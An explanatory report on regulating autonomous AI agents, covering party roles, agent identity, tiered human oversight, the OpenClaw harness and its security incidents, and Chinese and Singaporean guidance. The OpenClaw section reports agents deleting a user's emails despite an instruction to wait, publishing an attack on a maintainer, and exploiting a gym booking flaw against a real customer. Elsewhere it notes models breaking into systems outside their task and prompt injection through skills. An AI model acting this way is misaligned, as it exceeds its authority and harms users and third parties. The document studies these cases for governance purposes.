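# How governments regulate autonomous AI agents: identity, levels of oversight and who is responsible

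## What an AI agent is, and which parties stand behind it

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans and takes actions to reach a goal, with limited human approval of each step. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, an agent can search the airlines' websites, pick a fare, fill in the passenger's name and pay. Companies already sell agents that write code, file expense claims, answer customers and shop. Because such actions move money and change other people's computer systems, governments in Asia, Europe and North America are working out rules on how an agent should show what it is and for whom it acts, which actions need closer supervision, and how to divide duties among the companies and people behind it.

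### How an agent works

Take a traveller in London who types a request into the assistant of an online travel agency: a return flight to Lisbon, leaving on 12/5, under £200, paid with the card on file. The language model at the centre of the assistant cannot open a web page or charge a card. It produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and runs the loop in which it acts. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and a booking agent works the same way:

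1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the traveller's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance a fare search for a given date.
3. The harness runs the tool, if its permissions allow that, and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and proposes the next action. The cycle continues through the choice of fare, the passenger details and the payment, until the model returns a message ("your flight is booked") in place of a tool request.

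According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), "agent" now mostly means a system in which the model chooses the steps and their order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance, the system is a workflow, but the distinction is not sharp. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It increases with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the system's ability to adapt and its independence from supervision. Researchers can work with a sliding scale, but a law that imposes duties must specify which systems it covers, and lawmakers in China and the EU have each had to face that problem.

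The harness deserves as much attention from regulators as the model, because it determines a good part of an agent's behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test on 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the two runs did not necessarily use equal computing power. The paper also reports preliminary OpenAI experiments in which models were less prone to break into systems outside their task under the company's production harness and instructions than under its research set-up. In one evaluation, this propensity fell by as much as a hundredfold or more.

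### Five parties and one wrong ticket

Suppose the model reads 12/5 in the American order, so the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 5 December instead of 12 May. Shavit and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Five parties had some control over the London traveller's purchase.

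| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider: trains the model and supplies it to others | An AI company | How the model interprets requests, and when it asks for clarification |
| Agent operator: runs the harness | A software firm that hosts the assistant | Tools, permissions and logs |
| Deployer: puts the agent to use for its own purposes | The travel agency | Which tasks the assistant offers, and within what limits |
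| Principal: the one on whose behalf the agent acts | The traveller | The instruction, the card and any approval |
| Target service: the site or system on which the agent acts | The airline's website | Conditions of sale, confirmation and refunds |

The model provider's main chance to influence the booking came during training, before the traveller typed anything. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company puts its Claude models into ambiguous situations in training and rewards them for pausing rather than assuming. A model trained this way might have asked which date the traveller meant. Once the booking is under way, the provider can do much less. For example, Anthropic has no reliable way to group the requests from a customer's agent into one session.

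Before launch, the travel agency could have tested the assistant on dates written in the British order, or restricted it to refundable fares. The agent operator can best intervene at the payment step, after the model has requested the charge but before the harness carries it out. Gertler and colleagues distinguish two controls. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and a permission rule determines which actions within those limits need approval. A sandbox that confined the agent to airline websites would not have stopped it from buying the wrong ticket, but a rule that paused every payment and showed the traveller "5 December" would probably have caught the mistake.

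Asking the traveller to approve a purchase probably works only if the traveller reads the screen. Shavit and colleagues worry that people will come to approve requests without checking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise code edits, which a programmer can undo, but it is too late to step in once an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

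The airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase, or allowed free cancellation afterwards. To apply either rule only to agents, it would have to know that an agent was buying.

Shavit and colleagues conclude that when several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others, and the loss may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented it. They want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but leave open which one.

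One party can also hold several of these roles. Someone who runs agent software on a personal laptop is operator, deployer and principal at once, and an AI company that sells its own agent is both model provider and operator. Several researchers, including Shavit and colleagues, use "deployer" differently, to mean the company that runs the agent, listed in the table as the agent operator.

### The early research proposals

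Most of the ideas that governments now work with appeared in research papers from 2024 and 2025. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that outsiders could not tell who was using agents, or where, why and how. It examines three remedies: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and logs that investigators can consult after an incident. A follow-up, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), develops the proposal for identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers the wider set of shared systems that agents would need. It compares these to traffic lights and speed cameras, which matter for road safety as well as driver training.

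*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on law and economics for four problems that arise when one party acts for another, and all four appear in the flight booking. The traveller does not see the fares that the agent passed over (information asymmetry). It is unclear whether "book a flight" covers travel insurance (authority). The travel agency may earn a higher commission from one airline than from another (loyalty). The agent may hand the payment to a second agent that the traveller has never heard of (delegation). Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and whose decisions people cannot interpret, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

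The analogy with human agents is limited because an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot consent to the agency relationship or pay damages. The standard American summary of agency law, which Kolt cites, requires the agent's consent. Identifying the principal can also be hard. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that an agent can have several principals at once, including the developer and the deployer. The table above therefore uses "principal" for a role in the transaction, without implying who is liable.

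### Is it an agent, which agent, and for whom?

Agent identity is the information that lets others tell which agent is acting, who runs it and whom it acts for. A rule may require only one of these three pieces of information.

The airline needs to know whether it is dealing with an agent if it wants to ask for human confirmation or slow down automated searches. Laws that require bots to disclose themselves require only this information, as does the EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

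*Which agent is it?* If the airline knows only that the buyer is an AI, it can't tell whether this particular agent is easy to hijack or has a record of buying the wrong tickets. In the paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each "instance", roughly one session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident history of that one aircraft rather than of every Boeing 747. A name that the agent sends with its request is weak evidence of identity, since an attacker can copy it. A trustworthy ID has to withstand tampering in transit, forgery in the issuer's name, and the attachment of a genuine ID to a different agent. It also has to be clear what the ID identifies. Gertler and colleagues treat the acting system as the model together with its harness, and they find that no enacted AI law prescribes a common record of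 that pairing.

In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for establishing whom an agent acts for. Someone authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for legal action.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If the agent logs in with the traveller's own password, the airline knows whose account is being used but not that software is using it. If the agent shows a signed ID from a known operator, the airline may learn nothing about the traveller. Neither the password nor the ID establishes that the traveller allowed this purchase. Authentication proves who is acting, and authorisation establishes what that actor may do. The traveller authorises the agent through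 a delegation, a grant of limited authority such as "one return flight, under £200". The US standards agency NIST has taken up the technical problem of how software can prove such a grant to a stranger. A registry, an official or shared list of agents, their providers or their principals, could let the airline look up some of this information.

Identifying agents reduces people's privacy. Chan and colleagues pointed out in the visibility paper that if agents do much of what people used to do themselves, records about agents are close to records about people. The paper on IDs recommended only limited experiments, mainly in high-stakes settings such as financial transactions, and proposed letting agents without an ID keep their access to services.

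### Sector, action or autonomy

Under tiered oversight, supervision grows stricter with risk. Regulators can measure risk by the sector, the action or the agent's autonomy, and the flight booking falls in a different tier under each measure.

Existing law tends to regulate AI systems by sector or intended use. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes how the EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk by their intended use in specific contexts, and how US state laws attach duties to automated decisions in listed domains such as employment, housing and insurance. A company can usually tell in advance whether such a list covers it, but this is harder with a general-purpose agent, which may book a flight and then fill in an insurance form. The paper also points to harms outside any list, such as an agent favouring products on which the platform earns a commission.

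A tier can instead apply to a single action, depending on the action's stakes and reversibility. For example, an agent could search for fares without approval but would need approval to pay for one. Shavit and colleagues propose that the user authorise large irreversible transactions beforehand, and that actions that are easier to reverse be left for review afterwards. Reversibility depends partly on the target service, so the same payment matters less if the fare is refundable.

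Judging by Anthropic's usage data, such a rule would rarely interrupt agents. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications itself, and the sample covers only one provider's traffic, nearly half of it software engineering. The figures also count calls rather than tasks, so they could understate how many tasks include an irreversible step. A booking might take forty searches and page loads and one payment, so only about 2% of the calls would be irreversible even though every completed booking ends with one.

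The third measure is autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and grade it by the role that remains for the user:

- As *operator*, the traveller runs the search and the agent helps on request.
- As *collaborator*, the traveller shares the planning and the work with the agent.
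- As *consultant*, the traveller gives preferences while the agent leads.
- As *approver*, the traveller hears from the agent only at specified points, such as payment.
- As *observer*, the traveller can only watch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to ask permission before every step, while a simple one may run all day unattended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Any rule that uses these levels should name the scale, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a competing one in which level 3 is the AI as collaborator, whereas level 3 for Feng and colleagues is the user as consultant.

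Autonomy is also a poor measure of risk. When Anthropic had Claude score clusters of tool calls from 1 to 10, routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. If oversight depended on autonomy alone, the system checks would be watched more closely than the retrieval of medical records. For the wrong ticket, a rule about the action seems to fit best, because it applies at the one moment when a question would still have helped.

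### What binds and what does not

Governments and industry put such rules into documents of very different force, and press reports often run them together.

A *statute* is a law that a legislature has passed. Courts and regulators can enforce it, but only within its scope and once it takes effect. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it applied.

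A ministry or regulator issues an *administrative notice* under powers it already has, without a new vote. Some notices bind the firms the agency supervises. Others only explain how the agency interprets existing law, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does in its guidelines on product endorsements.

A *technical standard* is a specification, usually from a standards body or an industry group, that lets different products work together or meet a common level of security. Following it is voluntary unless a statute, a contract or a large customer requires it, but its defaults can still shape practice. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, came out in November 2024 without its own authorisation system. Later versions added one but left it optional, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that developers have applied it unevenly.

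A *draft bill* has no legal force, however detailed it is. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the FTC. In August 2026 it was still a discussion draft, released for comment.

*Voluntary guidance*, such as Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents, sets out good practice but carries no penalties. It can still gain some weight indirectly. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed practices would inform how courts judge whether a company took reasonable care. An operator that ignored such guidance and let its agent pay without asking would break no rule, but the traveller's lawyer might well cite the guidance in court to argue that the operator had not taken reasonable care.

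## OpenClaw: agent software that anyone can run

In the flight booking, a software firm ran the harness and a travel agency set its limits. A traveller who installs OpenClaw needs neither. OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and works with whichever AI model the user connects to it. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that people already use the software to book flights and check in. If it books the wrong date, the traveller has no agency or software firm to complain to.

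### From a weekend project to a foundation

Peter Steinberger, a developer working in Vienna, started OpenClaw in November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through the code's public change history. It began on 24 November as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and was then called Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised trademark concerns about "Clawdbot". According to Ecosyste.ms, by 30 January the project had 117,532 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-hosting site GitHub. By 26 August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

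Stars reflect attention to the project, but its actual use is harder to measure. In mid-2026, the OpenClaw Foundation announced a figure of 4.5 million new installations a week, while the project's home page cites a Fast Company figure of half a million running systems. Either most installations are short-lived or automated, or the two figures count different things.

OpenClaw can browse the web, fill in forms, read and write files, send email and run commands on the operating system. It remembers earlier conversations and can act on a schedule. According to the OpenClaw documentation, its tools run directly on the user's machine in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons made up mostly of written instructions for the agent. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. *VeriGrey*, a March 2026 paper on testing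 agents, tested OpenClaw and notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets the agent find and install further skills by itself.

Steinberger and volunteers wrote the early code. In February 2026, Steinberger announced plans to join OpenAI and hand the project to a foundation. The foundation is now a US non-profit with paid staff and donors including OpenAI, Amazon and the University of Michigan. It signs every release, but Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and most maintainers have day jobs elsewhere.

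The user is then the operator, deployer and principal. A separate company provides the model, unless the user runs one locally. The operator is easier to identify when a company builds a product on the code, as Microsoft did with its Scout assistant.

### What went wrong

Many users left their agents reachable from the public internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 such installations on 31 January 2026 (*OpenClaw in the Wild*, 2026). The security firm SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 while the number was still climbing and judged 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Later figures vary widely. longform.social (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 for February with Censys's 63,070 for 31 March and attributes the gap to different dates and methods. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper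 that classifies agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable. An exposed installation has not necessarily been broken into, and the count of directly exploitable installations is probably the most useful of these figures.

The add-ons, called skills, were another weak point. In February 2026 the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub (cited in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, 2026). Another firm, Snyk, found more than 280 skills that leaked personal data or API keys, which software uses to log in to other services (listed in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, 2026). An attacker may not need an add-on, because an agent that reads web pages and email can mistake text hidden in them for instructions, a weakness known as prompt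 injection.

Some of the damage happened without an attacker. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but that didn't work, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

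Willison describes two other cases in which people other than the agent's user were harmed. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer at the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected an agent's code contribution, and the agent published an article attacking Shambaugh's character. Willison adds that a person could easily have prompted this. In August, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that an Australian gym's website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested the flaw by cancelling a real customer's reservation, which moved its user up the waiting list.

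### What governments did

Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about OpenClaw early in 2026, but the longest series of warnings came from Chinese authorities. On 10 March, China's national computer emergency response centre issued an alert about weak default settings, stolen credentials, accidental deletion and poisoned plug-ins, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relayed the alert in Thailand and included prompt injection among the dangers.

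A day later, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform published "six dos and six don'ts", as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reported. The Chinese text, reprinted in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), covers offices, software development, personal assistants and financial trading. It advises companies to keep unapproved agents off internal networks and retain full logs, and traders to have a human check and an emergency cut-off. It advises everyone to require a second confirmation before an agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings, so the level of oversight depends on the action.

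The text's title describes its measures as recommendations, and it lists no penalties, although it uses the word "forbid" several times. A separate March warning, also on Huanqiu, similarly advises industrial firms "in principle" to forbid OpenClaw system-level permissions. Support for OpenClaw in China continued. Tencent assigned full-time maintainers to the project, and the Foundation scheduled its flagship conference for Shenzhen in December 2026.

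The early advice was mostly for people and firms running the software. On 22 March the emergency response centre and an industry association issued broader guidance, with separate recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also issued guidance. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (28 May 2026) advised individuals not to install the open-source version on devices that hold sensitive data.

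China's standards bodies meanwhile began work on agents in general. In spring 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a 90-page report on agent safety. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) describes the report as a shift from ad-hoc warnings to more systematic governance. The report sorts risks by four capabilities of an agent (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with countermeasures for each. It focuses mostly on near-term operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that cascade between systems, but it also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It proposes eight new standards and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years. The first is a basic security framework, and the others include standards for testing,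 connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and the classification of agent applications by security.

China's internet regulator has proposed a mandatory standard on basic security for agent applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The standard would cover identity, permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs and emergency shutdown, with duties for manufacturers, developers and operators. Critics object that the definition of an agent is still unclear, that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) has since added the standard to its drafting plan, which starts the drafting process but creates no duties yet. On 1 July, TC260 also issued a practice guideline on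 deploying and using agents, which USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes as support for individuals and organisations.

If the mandatory standard takes effect, it will raise the question of who counts as the "developer" or "operator" of a free program that a Chinese user downloads from an American non-profit. The March warnings could be issued without answering that question.

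### Who could carry a duty

**The user** has the most control in theory, because users choose the permissions, hold the logs and can switch the machine off. But *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) points to a growing number of people without the expertise to judge the risks, and the Foundation boasts that many had never written a line of code. The Chinese advice to inspect a skill's code before installing it is of little use to them. In China, some pay strangers to install OpenClaw, which Shanghai Jian Qiao University's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, compares to paying someone to open the door and perhaps letting in a thief. A programmer could meet a duty to use a separate account and a sandbox in an afternoon, but many other users would have to give up the software or buy a managed version.

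Censys found the exposed installations from outside, so a company that hosts OpenClaw in its cloud could presumably scan its own addresses and warn affected customers without reading anyone's messages.

**The add-on marketplace**, ClawHub, receives each skill before users install it and can refuse or remove it. It can't monitor what the skill leads an agent to do on someone's computer, which depends on the permissions there. Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 listings on 22 June 2026 in *After the Party*. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and 85% of the readable ones contained signs of sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or using credentials. ClawHub displays the results of three automated scanners, but they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three scanned.

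To find out which scanner was right, two experienced annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged anything that deserved human review, a broader category than malware. When the results are weighted to represent the 276 skills the sample was drawn from, the best scanner caught 61% of the problem cases and the worst caught 22%. That pool was small and limited to skills unchanged since March, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace, but they are too low to justify relying on a scanner alone.

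Human review looks more feasible than the size of the marketplace suggests. Xiong and Zhang's counts rose by about 133 listings a day between 22 June and 14 July. If each review took ten minutes, four full-time reviewers could keep up with that growth, whereas the pace of March and April would have required about twenty. Reviewing the existing stock would take roughly six person-years. Appeals and updates to old skills would add to the work. In one month the project's team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, about 460 of them from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

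**The maintainers** see bug reports, and by default each installation sends the Foundation only a daily version check, so they can't see what any agent is doing. They do control the default settings. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard blamed much of the exposure on a default that made OpenClaw accept connections from the whole internet rather than only from the user's own machine. Changing a default protects every new user at once, but people who don't update stay at risk, and most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running old versions.

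Steinberger argues that critics exaggerate. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and published the failures as *Agents of Chaos*. He objected that they had disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, "as if this is what users get out of the box". His objection is fair about the guardrails but less so about the sandbox, which users have to configure themselves.

A duty to handle every security report would require a lot of work. The OpenClaw project received 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April, about twelve a day, and closed 746 of them as invalid. Stricter defaults also make the software less convenient, and maintainers told GitHub that users had complained about tighter restrictions.

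**The model provider** takes part in every step of the loop, so it may see more of an agent's conduct than anyone except the user. In the gym case, whoever hosted the model must have processed both the discovery of the flaw and the cancellation. A provider can train models to refuse such acts, and it can close accounts. It would have been less able to help Yue, whose instruction to wait had dropped out of the conversation before the deletions began. Watching for misconduct would mean scanning people's private mail and files, and some innocent users would be cut off by mistake. Without a reliable way to link one agent's requests, a provider might also miss harm spread over many small steps. Users who dislike the scrutiny can switch to a local model, which runs without sending any requests to a provider.

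### Whether to spare the authors

The case for sparing open-source authors from liability is strong when they are volunteers, who earn nothing from the code and cannot recall it. OpenClaw's licence allows anyone to copy and change the program, so a harmful agent may be running a version that its original authors have never seen. If liability drove these volunteers out, the copies would remain without the people who fix them. Steinberger adds that openness made the software safer faster, because outsiders could find and fix flaws.

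The counterargument is that there may be nobody else to hold responsible. Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent behind the article and publicly asked its owner to come forward. The owner eventually did, but anonymously. The publisher of a malicious skill may be just as hard to find, and no provider monitors a model that runs locally. The Foundation, by contrast, has a legal identity, staff and wealthy donors.

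That argument is more useful for finding someone to regulate than for deciding who is to blame. It seems reasonable to ask the Foundation to set safe defaults, fix flaws promptly and remove skills known to be malicious, since it already controls these things. Individual contributors could stay exempt, and the Foundation would not be responsible for everything an agent does on a stranger's computer. Whether EU law would treat it as a "provider" is a separate question. But none of this would have helped Shambaugh, who needed to know whose agent it was.

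## Singapore's voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it, and Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry (MDDI) described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world.

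Teo conceded at the launch that the framework was unfinished but thought it better to state some expectations while companies were still designing their agents, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). Teo also hoped that foreign providers would learn what to follow when serving clients in Singapore.

The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. More than 60 companies had commented on the first version. IMDA added a discussion of what can go wrong when several agents work together, two more factors for judging risk, ways to detect careless approvals, and procedures for reviewing changes to an agent. It also added 15 case studies, but these are mostly companies' accounts of their own systems, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence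 that the methods work.

The framework has four parts: limiting risk in advance, making humans accountable, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users.

### How IMDA judges risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how much harm an error would do and how likely the error is. The harm depends on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. Errors become more likely as the agent gains autonomy, as its task and the surrounding system become more complex, and as it reads more untrusted material, such as web pages. IMDA also counts it as a risk if an outside supplier provides or runs the agent, because the organisation may see and control less of what the agent does. IMDA added this last factor and system complexity in May.

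The assistant that bought the wrong ticket to Lisbon is risky by most of these factors because it reads the open web and makes purchases that the traveller can't reverse.

IMDA does not assign weights or thresholds to the factors. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so two travel agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant while both following the framework.

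To reduce the risk, IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits in the software to instructions in the prompt. For example, if an agent should not delete files, the organisation should withhold the deletion tool rather than tell the model not to use it. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw applies this preference to human approval as well, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. Summer Yue's agent lost such an instruction before it began deleting emails.

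### A company that sorted its tickets

Dayos, a business software company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a human. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action was reversible, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

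| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Act once the user confirms its proposal, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to how they exchange data | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

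When a connection fails, the agent checks the logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix. An engineer reviews the summary, and nothing runs until the engineer approves the fix. In Tier 1, the agent works with the user until the user is satisfied. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly. According to Dayos, the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

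Out of 1,000 tickets, engineers would approve the agent's work on 300 and humans would handle another 100 entirely. This is far more manageable than reviewing all 1,000, and it lets engineers focus on tickets where a mistake would be serious.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset does not undo whatever the impostor has already read or copied. Only the requester confirms the reset in advance, and the audit may come days later. Access requests in Tier 1 also seem hard to distinguish from permission changes in Tier 3, and the agent itself classifies the tickets. Unless its permissions block Tier 3 actions, a misclassified ticket could bypass the engineer altogether. Dayos reports no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often any of this happens.

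### Identity and permissions

IMDA recommends that organisations give every agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and link it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Records should show whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person. A central system should issue and track all the identities, so that the organisation knows which agents it has and can remove those it no longer needs.

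Permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not pass from one agent to another. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that existing login systems handle agent permissions poorly. These systems are usually designed for one user with a fixed set of permissions, whereas an agent may serve several people with different rights or create other agents to do part of its work.

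Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, shows how narrow delegation can work. Before each monthly payroll run, the company's human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent never receives salary or bank details, so an attacker who takes control of it cannot get them from it.

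These measures identify an agent to the organisation that runs it. They would not have helped the airline in the Lisbon example, or Scott Shambaugh, who needed to know whose agent had published an attack on him. On 4 November 2026, member of Parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but said only that the government would assess whether such a registry might eventually be needed.

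IMDA, Google, Cloudflare and two other companies are exploring whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also identify agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI companies to develop a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them.

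### Who has which duties

Organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Within an organisation, IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what agents may be used for; product teams build, test and monitor them; security teams set minimum protections and try to break them; and users follow the rules and report problems.

A deployer that uses an outside supplier should agree on their duties in a contract and ask for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these features, the deployer should look for another product or give the agent less to do. A large bank can probably insist on such terms, but a small travel agency buying a standard product will have much less leverage.

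The framework covers suppliers' own obligations in less detail. IMDA addressed them in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that summarises meetings of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives between March and May. The group started by listing what each party can and cannot control. "Model developer" here means what earlier sections called the model provider. The system provider builds the agent and often runs it too.

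| Party | Within its control | Outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool provider | The tool's code, security, access rules and rate limits | When the agent chooses to call the tool |
| System provider | The agent's instructions, tools, safeguards and approval features | How the deployer uses the agent and relies on its output |
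| Deployer | The use case, permissions and procedures for human oversight | Design flaws in the system, failures of outside tools |
| End user | Instructions, monitoring, approvals assigned to the user | Design flaws in the system, failures of outside tools |

The group disagreed about how much responsibility model developers should have. Some members thought developers should deal only with general risks, such as false output or weak resistance to malicious prompts, because they cannot anticipate every use. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model's behaviour, so they should build in strong protections and tell everyone downstream about the remaining weaknesses.

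### Which actions need a human

IMDA suggests human approval for four sorts of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or paying
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

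In a later written parliamentary answer, on 6 May, the ministry said more firmly that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review (MDDI, 2026).

IMDA lists sending messages as irreversible, so its guidance on human approval, taken literally, covers every reply from an AI customer service agent. Few companies would have an employee approve each reply about opening hours, so in practice a deployer has to decide which messages are important enough to need approval.

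IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without pages of logs. Letting the human edit a complex plan may work better than offering only "approve" and "reject". For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, takes a similar approach. It reads files without asking, but by default it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, though a suspicious variation on the command triggers a new request. When a command is hard to read, CodeBuddy explains it in plain language, for example by saying that the command will back up a database without changing it.

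### Testing, monitoring and training

IMDA wants organisations to test agents before deployment, checking every step of the work as well as the final result. An agent may reach the right answer after calling the wrong tool or skipping an approval. Since the same agent can behave differently on the same task, testers should repeat each test and vary the inputs.

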